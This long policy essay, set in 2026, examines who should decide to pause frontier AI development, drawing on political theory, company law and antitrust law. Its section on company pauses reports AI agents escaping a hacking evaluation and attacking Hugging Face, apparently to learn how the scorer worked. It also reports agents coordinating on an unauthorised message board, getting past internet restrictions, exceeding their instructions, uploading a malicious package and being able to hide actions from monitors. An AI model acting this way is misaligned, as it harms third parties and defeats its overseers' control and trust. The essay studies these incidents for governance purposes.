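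Locke recommended government as the remedy, but immediately added that absolute monarchs are only men, and that little improves if one man commands everyone else and judges his own case. The same objection applies to Trump's claim that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs.

Locke's principle therefore supports an independent judge, and neither a company nor an executive branch that is itself racing qualifies. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence might come closer. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in the autumn of 2026 its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Ramos wants an independent oversight institution with its own staff and money, and on this argument she is right to ask for more than a government department.

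### Elections and appeals

Voters can vote a president out, and a company can challenge a government order in court. The public has neither remedy against a developer such as Anthropic, even if a model puts their hospital at risk.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to care about this even when the company behaves well. He defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. A kind master who never interferes still dominates his slaves, because their safety depends on his mood. Pettit applies this idea to private power as well as to states. The public is in a weak position if its safety depends on Amodei remaining cautious, even if he does.

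A government can also fail the same test. The Commerce Department did not publish its June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so outsiders could hardly contest it, and the department withdrew it after 18 days, sooner than most court cases finish. A federal judge did suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Elections are slower than courts, and voters have to judge a president's AI policy together with everything else he has done.

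Appeals also favour developers. A developer can appeal if the state wrongly stops it, but if the state wrongly lets it continue, there is usually no order to appeal against, and the people at risk must wait for an election or sue after the damage is done. A legislature could reduce this imbalance by requiring officials to publish their reasons for allowing a dangerous model as well as for blocking one.

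Accountability gives governments an advantage over companies, but only where officials act openly and under rules. A department that secretly instructs one company has little accountability for that instruction.

### Rivals that would rather continue

An independent evaluator with a good reputation could meet many of the demands the public can make on grounds of risk or partiality, but it could not make a reluctant competitor stop. That requires the power to bind companies that haven't agreed.

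The letter's signatories described what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever the others do, yet all of them may prefer that everyone slow down. Joseph Raz's theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) fits this situation well. Raz argues that authority over people is normally legitimate if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. If Altman, Amodei and Hassabis meant what they wrote in September, they have reason to slow down together but can't easily do it separately, so a law would help them do what they already think they should.

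On Raz's account, a company that sees no danger still has a reason to slow down if the danger is real. If the danger is imaginary, the law loses much of its claim to obedience. Amodei and Trump disagree mostly about whether the danger is real, so theories of authority alone can't resolve their dispute.

Companies could also try to bind each other by contract, but a contract covers only those who sign it and may violate antitrust law. Karpf makes a similar point about inspection. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and he thinks such monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. Only this argument for public authority supports state power over the whole industry, including companies that are already careful.

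A state can enforce a slowdown only within its jurisdiction. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed further, he writes, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

Sinha describes a model of this race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. It has two players, and what they do depends on four things: the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how much it costs to lose control of the AI, and how uncertain they are that there is a prize at all. Four outcomes are possible:

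| Outcome | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up |
| Preemption | Both race |

A law can solve the Trust problem among American companies, because each knows that the state will hold the others to it, but no authority has that power over the United States and China. According to Sinha, the model's way out of Subversion is for the laggard to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting off its chips doesn't achieve that. He complains that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Trump, by saying that whoever wins AI wins, puts the winner's gain at its maximum, which in this model leaves the least room for agreement.

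Training is also hard to observe from outside, which is a problem for both a law and a treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Sinha compares these tests to self-improvement by AI, because a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

### Governments that lack the expertise or the wish

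Raz's account also limits what governments may decide. He wrote that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, because she would do no better by deferring to it. The engineers at OpenAI probably know more than any official about what their models can do. This weakens the state's claim to make technical judgements, but not its claim to coordinate companies, because even a perfectly informed company can't make its rivals stop.

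Trump has signed an executive order that could help officials learn more about frontier models. It asks frontier companies to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Ramos thinks that assessing such systems so quickly would require massive public expertise, and she wants governments to use a pause to build it. The slowness of political institutions is a further difficulty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

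A government's unwillingness to act is harder to fix than a lack of skill. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump has refused to slow AI and that Congress is divided and inactive on regulating it. Ramos concludes that governments that fail to act are more at fault than negligent companies, because citizens elected them to provide safety first. But a government's neglect of its duty doesn't transfer that duty to Anthropic. The company can still stop its own training, publish what it knows and ask for a law, but its disagreement with elected officials doesn't entitle it to speak for the electorate.

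An elected government may also decide, after considering the evidence, that slowing down is the greater danger. People who want governments to choose the pace have to accept that some will choose a fast one. Most Americans in the September polls wanted slower development, so Trump's choice can be criticized as unrepresentative, but presidents often act against majority opinion on single issues without losing the right to govern.

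### Capture and abuse

Vice President JD Vance said that the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. The theory behind this suspicion comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. A favourable rule is worth so much to a few companies that they will pay for lobbying and campaigns, while it costs each voter so little that few notice. One of the things an industry wants most from the state is a barrier against new competitors.

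AI rules could easily favor established companies. Large companies can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't, and if each capability requires a certificate, the companies that already have certificates keep their market position. A company that helps write the safety test may also favor a test it has already passed.

The events of 2026 only partly fit Stigler's theory. Sinha reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned the president and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories, so the industry was divided. He also notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company has usually not captured a regulator that is punishing it. Stigler allowed for burdensome rules but thought they were exceptional. His theory can explain the telephone calls just as well, which suggest that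 companies also use their access to officials to prevent regulation.

The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to keep the regulated companies from drafting the regulator's rules, funding it or staffing it. It is a weak reason to let companies set the pace, because an industry that can bend a regulator to its interests would pursue those interests at least as well without one. It is a stronger argument for Sacks's preference for competition and lawsuits over new agencies, though lawsuits come too late for the worst risks.

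Even an official whom no company has captured can misuse the authority to stop AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained in November that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, Freedom Bunker reports. The complaint is a little unfair, since Amodei's June essay treats the state both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny, according to The Decoder. A president with unrestricted authority to halt models could use it selectively against companies that had criticised him. In his post about guardrails, Trump mocked Amodei by name and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

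On the day the employees' letter appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drew a different conclusion from similar fears. He argued that giving everyone access to a "personal superintelligence" would keep a few firms and states from controlling the future. Wide access would make it harder for anyone to abuse a power to halt AI. It would also make a pause nearly impossible, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once millions of people have copies.

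A legislature can instead limit the power itself. It could require published evidence of a specific danger, apply the same standard to every developer, let a court review each order quickly, and make the order expire unless officials renew it with new reasons. Officials could still act in bad faith, but a judge could see what they had done and reverse it.

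## When a company pauses on its own: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work more than once without a government order. Each company chose what to stop and what evidence would justify starting again. Most of these pauses were short and let related work continue.

Several of them concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that follows pretraining. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model only processes data during pretraining, but during RL it often runs code and uses other tools, so it can do damage before its training is finished.

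### The attack on Hugging Face

One early pause affected only OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests.

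The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents were working through ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can turn security flaws into working attacks. According to Fortune (2026), they broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI has not named. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

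Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A company can't stop something it hasn't noticed, which is a basic limit on unilateral pauses. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

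### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes what the company stopped after the attack. OpenAI first halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

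By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it had announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

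OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and extend its monitoring. If the new system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the staff on duty now make some decisions to pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It has since asked California to legally require monitoring during training and evaluation.

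The large RL run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence was a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

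That is a large improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough. A model can also pass a test based on the last accident and still fail in a way nobody anticipated.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the pause to a different disclosure, made a few hours earlier, that OpenAI agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they reposted freely available information from the Securities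 and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The 20 September incident is the better-supported explanation, since OpenAI named it as the trigger in its own report.

OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to "hit pause" again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. OpenAI reported the restart about three weeks later, on 23 October.

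OpenAI held back one model for longer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model and praised it for respecting such limits. Good results for one version evidently don't carry over to the next, so a developer has to be willing to stop again with each new version.

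In an essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They added that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Google continued its work and announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, as 9to5Google reported.

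### Anthropic's pauses

In August the two companies publicly took opposite positions. Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

But Anthropic's models had also misbehaved in tests. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most came from Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts allow only a rough comparison, because they depend on how often and under what conditions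 the institute tested each model.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments, in which a model practises tasks. This is consistent with its statements earlier in the month, because stopping particular tests and environments is much less than pausing a model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, called the temporary changes of pace a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

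The November delay in pretraining was different. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had acted "proactively", without any safety or security incident or credible concern that one had occurred (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, which makes the models harder to steal, and it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for part of the lost time.

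Freedom Bunker reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

The 14-day wait before a new frontier model is allowed to help build later ones slows development less. If a new frontier model appeared every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12% at most. It is useful mainly because it gives staff time to study a model before that model influences its successors. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

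Rivals did not follow with their own delays. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, the last of the four Gemini 4 models that Freedom Bunker lists, 12 days before Amodei's announcement. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow. OpenAI's essay, published a few hours after Amodei's, proposed capability limits that laboratories would agree on. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the essay did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limits.

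The four main pauses compare as follows:

| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face attack, then Astra's hacking ability | Agent got past internet restrictions | Probably its models' conduct in cyber tests | No incident, according to Amodei |
| What stopped | RL on models for deployment (two weeks); largest RL run (until 28 August) | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models |
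| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work on less capable models | Other training | Smaller-scale research |
| Who decided | OpenAI, partly under its own framework | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Outside check | METR studied the attack, but OpenAI judged when to restart | No independent approval of the restart reported | None reported | Embedded evaluators, as far as their access allows |
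| Condition for lifting | New security and safety requirements in place | OpenAI "confident" in added safeguards | None reported | Anthropic satisfied with security and alignment, in January at the earliest |
| Rivals meanwhile | Anthropic said it needed no pause of its top models | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI restarted its largest RL run | Google had just released Gemini 4 Neon; OpenAI proposed shared limits |

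### The promise Anthropic weakened

Anthropic had promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now commits to holding such a model back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which quotes Axios. The new policy drops the firm promise and relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

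Anthropic argues that a laboratory that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. It repeated this argument in a June 2026 report on how developers might pause together, which Fudan University has summarised. The company therefore wants a pause in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and can verify that the others have stopped.

This is a reasonable argument against an indefinite pause by one company. It also fits a "surgical" pause, which lasts only as long as the leading company stays ahead of its rivals. But if Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the policy would rarely require a pause longer than that, however dangerous the model is. A company that wants to continue also has a reason to conclude that its rivals have caught up. Every other developer can make the same argument about Anthropic.

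In his November essay, Amodei made a promise without this exception. He believes AI can be built safely, and he wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would discover its mistake in time and then stop. The promise is also hard to reconcile with a policy that lets the company continue once it has lost its lead.

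The revised policy doesn't seem to have caused the November delay, which Amodei presented as voluntary. OpenAI's framework contributed to the August delay, because Astra approached a threshold the company had defined in advance. This is some evidence that a written threshold can restrain a developer that would rather continue. However, OpenAI itself decided 25 days later that its safeguards were sufficient, so the framework left the most important judgement with the company.

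### Embedded evaluators

If a developer judges its own safeguards, outsiders need another way to check whether a pause is real and has achieved anything. Amodei's main answer is embedded evaluators with employee-like access, who could confirm that a training run had not started or test a fix before the company resumed work. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, recommends similar steps.

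A pilot review at OpenAI suggests how useful this could be. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the company's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs when they reported in October. Reviewers can find a weakness in a single visit, but someone has to stay or return to check whether the company has fixed it.

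According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI are doing a good thing by admitting evaluators but haven't given them the full access they promised. Even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect, and full access is expensive and inconvenient. Some restrictions are reasonable, since letting an evaluator copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) gives thieves another person to steal them from. But a company shouldn't be able to use secrecy to withhold evidence that would show whether it had paused.

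Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But public agencies employ those supervisors, and banks can't choose or dismiss them. Under a voluntary arrangement, an AI company decides whom to admit and on what terms, and can end the arrangement, so evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

Payment raises a similar problem, though industry money isn't always disqualifying. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its income from fees those banks must pay. These fees do less harm than a private contract because a bank can't withhold them after a critical report. AI developers could pay a compulsory levy into a common fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators.

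Public selection of evaluators wouldn't completely remove conflicts of interest like those critics see in METR's ties to Anthropic, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or have friends there. Evaluators could at least disclose their ties, decline to evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest, and wait before taking a job with a company they have inspected. An evaluator with ties to Anthropic may also be too harsh on OpenAI, so disclosure protects the companies too.

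Even bank supervisors, who have legal powers, don't always get results. The Federal Reserve concluded in 2023 that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic can only warn the company or, if the agreement allows it, the public. thezvi likewise worries that safety testing in general, which the major laboratories already do, restrains nobody unless a bad result has consequences.

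### What company law allows

Directors of an ordinary American company can usually defend a short safety pause. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, judges generally don't second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflicting interest. A two-week halt after OpenAI's agents had hacked five services would be easy to defend.

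A costly pause purely for the public's benefit would be harder to defend. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge rejected a policy at the classified ads company Craigslist because its directors openly aimed not to maximise the company's value for stockholders.

Public benefit corporations such as Anthropic have more freedom. Their directors must balance shareholders' interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. OpenAI's operating company has the same legal form; SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) identifies it as OpenAI Group PBC.

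Delaware law protects how directors balance competing interests as long as they are informed and disinterested and some sensible person would approve their decision. This protection applies equally to a decision to continue training and a decision to pause. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balance. Members of the public can't, because directors owe them no legal duty in striking it.

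As Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing part of the board, and eventually a majority. Directors they elect don't depend on investors for their seats, so they should find it easier to support an expensive pause. The trustees can't order a pause themselves, though, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement.

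A non-profit controls OpenAI's business, an arrangement OpenAI kept after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that the non-profit's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and that any wish to build it must come second. On that reading, the non-profit could support a long pause, or even a decision never to build such a system, without abandoning its purpose.

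Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 on the condition that the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI's directors therefore seem to have an even stronger legal basis for a safety pause than Anthropic's. State attorneys general also oversee charities, so a public official could ask OpenAI why it had not paused.

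Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Directors must strike the same balance after a listing, but their choice is more uncomfortable because investors can sell as soon as they hear of a pause, and employees who own shares can see the same day what it has cost them.

Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the balance. In a private benefit corporation they need 2% of the shares, but in a listed one they need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic, 2% would be worth well over a billion dollars, so many more investors can sue now that it is listed.

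A public listing may also make it riskier to announce a pause that isn't real. US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to the share price, and the date Anthropic starts training its next flagship model is probably one. If the company secretly began pretraining in December, shareholders could sue and the Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate, but only if they found out, most likely from an employee or an embedded evaluator.

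## When companies want to pause together: the obstacle of antitrust law

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or temporarily pause its development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and the condition is demanding because the developers would need a way to check on each other and would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify such limits, but conceded that such arrangements took decades to build.

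According to Fortune (2026), the leading laboratories were unlikely to agree to a pause because three of them were heading for stock market listings. Even companies that wanted to pause together would face antitrust law, under which any deal between competitors to hold back a product is suspect.

### Why companies want an agreement

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both its profits and the danger it faces.

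| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both continue and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by pausing.

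A contract can change this by penalizing a company that breaks the pause. If the penalty is 2 points, A gets only 2 points by cheating on a partner that has stopped, so A prefers to stop too.

Anthropic's statement implies different numbers. If it would really stop once it knew that the others had, continuing alone must be worth less than 3 to it, perhaps because it fears what its own model might do. A company with those preferences needs proof that its rivals have stopped, but it doesn't need a penalty to make it stop too.

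The table also describes an ordinary price cartel. Two petrol stations would earn more if both kept their prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. Antitrust law tries to keep them competing because drivers benefit. A judge will therefore be suspicious when rivals agree not to outdo each other, even if their motives are good.

### The Sherman Act and the engineers' defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would forbid most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court doesn't consider the reasons for it.

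Agreements to restrict output, like price fixing, belong to this second group. A joint halt in AI development looks much like an agreement to restrict output. Customers could still buy the existing models, but the sellers' agreement would make them wait longer for better ones.

Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to restrictions on output, for example when they have little experience of the arrangement, or when an industry can't offer its product without some cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this more lenient test to college sport because teams can't play without common rules, but it still struck down the NCAA's limits on televised football. Frontier developers could argue that their case is equally unusual, but each of them can sell a chatbot without the others' cooperation.

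A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended an ethical rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce shoddy engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their own trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that courts are also unlikely to accept the argument that competition is too dangerous for AI.

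The engineers banned bidding on simple projects as well as risky ones, whereas a pause could apply only to models that had failed a safety test. The people at risk from AI are also mostly bystanders rather than customers. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more lenient for such reasons. But a narrower pause would only partly meet the Court's objections, which were to the kind of argument the engineers made as well as to the breadth of their rule.

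David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he wrote that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine allows a restriction necessary to a legitimate joint project. It would suit companies that run joint tests and hold back their models until the results are in, but it is a poor fit for a bare promise to slow down.

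John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the laboratories had hurt themselves by talking about slowing down. He said they could have proposed developing safety protocols together, which would have delayed releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise advises companies to invest jointly in safety research but set their timelines independently. This is sensible legal advice, but companies that follow it give up the coordinated pause.

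### One failed test, four arrangements

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme in which a failed safety test triggers a pause. Schuett told Marketplace (*You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, 2023) that it might lead to many pauses, each lasting as long as the danger required, whereas the Future of Life Institute had asked for a single six-month pause.

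Suppose company A tests an unfinished model and finds that it can copy itself onto other computers and earn money to pay for them. Company A stops work on that model and similar ones, and withholds the related research. Company B, which is building something similar, learns of the result and stops too. Both companies investigate the danger and add safeguards, and they resume once their models meet a set threshold.

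The legal risk depends on why B stops. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines the four versions that Alaga and Schuett describe.

In the voluntary version, B hears about A's result and decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. The antitrust risk is low because Section 1 requires an agreement, and courts don't infer one merely because rivals react to each other in the same way. But B is free to continue, as it would in the table above.

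A public offer to stop if a rival stops is legally riskier. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. On a conference call with analysts, its chief executive had described how the company would end a price war if its competitor cooperated. The competitor never accepted, but the FTC treated the statement as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. Anthropic's statement has a similar form, though it concerns a danger to the public rather than prices.

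In the second version, A and B sign a contract to commission tests, report failures to each other and pause. B now pauses because it promised A it would. This is the riskiest version, since a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output. Schuett himself told Marketplace that such a contract is "probably just illegal".

In the third version, A and B each sign a separate contract with an auditor, which tests A's model and tells B to stop if the model fails. Felstead finds this easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. But B's output still falls because A failed a test, and each company knows that the other has signed.

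Courts disagree about when rivals that use the same intermediary are conspiring. In separate cases, customers accused casino hotels in Atlantic City and Las Vegas of conspiring through pricing software from the same supplier. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026, partly because the hotels had allegedly supplied private data knowing that their competitors did the same. Another appeals court had rejected the Las Vegas case a year earlier, on somewhat different allegations. An auditor that passes information about unreleased models between AI companies could prompt a similar dispute.

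In the fourth version, a law requires B to stop. This removes the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring.

Felstead observes that whatever makes a pause credible also helps an antitrust plaintiff. A written commitment proves an agreement existed. Notices of failed tests show that the companies carried it out, and penalties for leaving show that they meant to bind each other. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but no company could safely rely on it.

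Embedded evaluators raise the same difficulty. If an evaluator told OpenAI that Anthropic had not yet begun pretraining, it would be passing product plans between competitors. It could more safely report to a public agency, or publish only whether each company had kept its commitment.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs consider the public replies to the essay part of an illegal agreement that began with the employees' letter in July. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026),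 they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The claim looks weak on the public evidence. The executives praised a proposal without setting a limit or a date, and Google later released four models. The July letter asked the government for help, which American antitrust law generally allows competitors to do together. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything. Legal 500 reports that a judge recently dismissed a claim that Google's contracts had held back search engines, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed.

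A signed agreement to pause would be much easier to challenge in court. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against signing even if they expect to win, because years of litigation would be too expensive.

### Five ways out

The main remedies all require action by a public body, but they differ in how much protection from antitrust law they give and in whether they apply to a company that refuses to take part.

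| Route | Who must act | Protection from private lawsuits | Binds unwilling rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | None directly, though it may persuade a judge | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, at the companies' request | None directly | No |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president and the attorney general | A legal defence for conduct within the agreement | No |
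| Exemption | Congress | As much as the statute grants | No |
| Duty to stop | Congress | Complete for whatever the law requires | Yes |

The two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines and took comments until 24 April. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, urged the agencies to protect joint safety tests and research, as long as safety wasn't a pretext for a cartel. Abbott wanted no protection for plain agreements on output.

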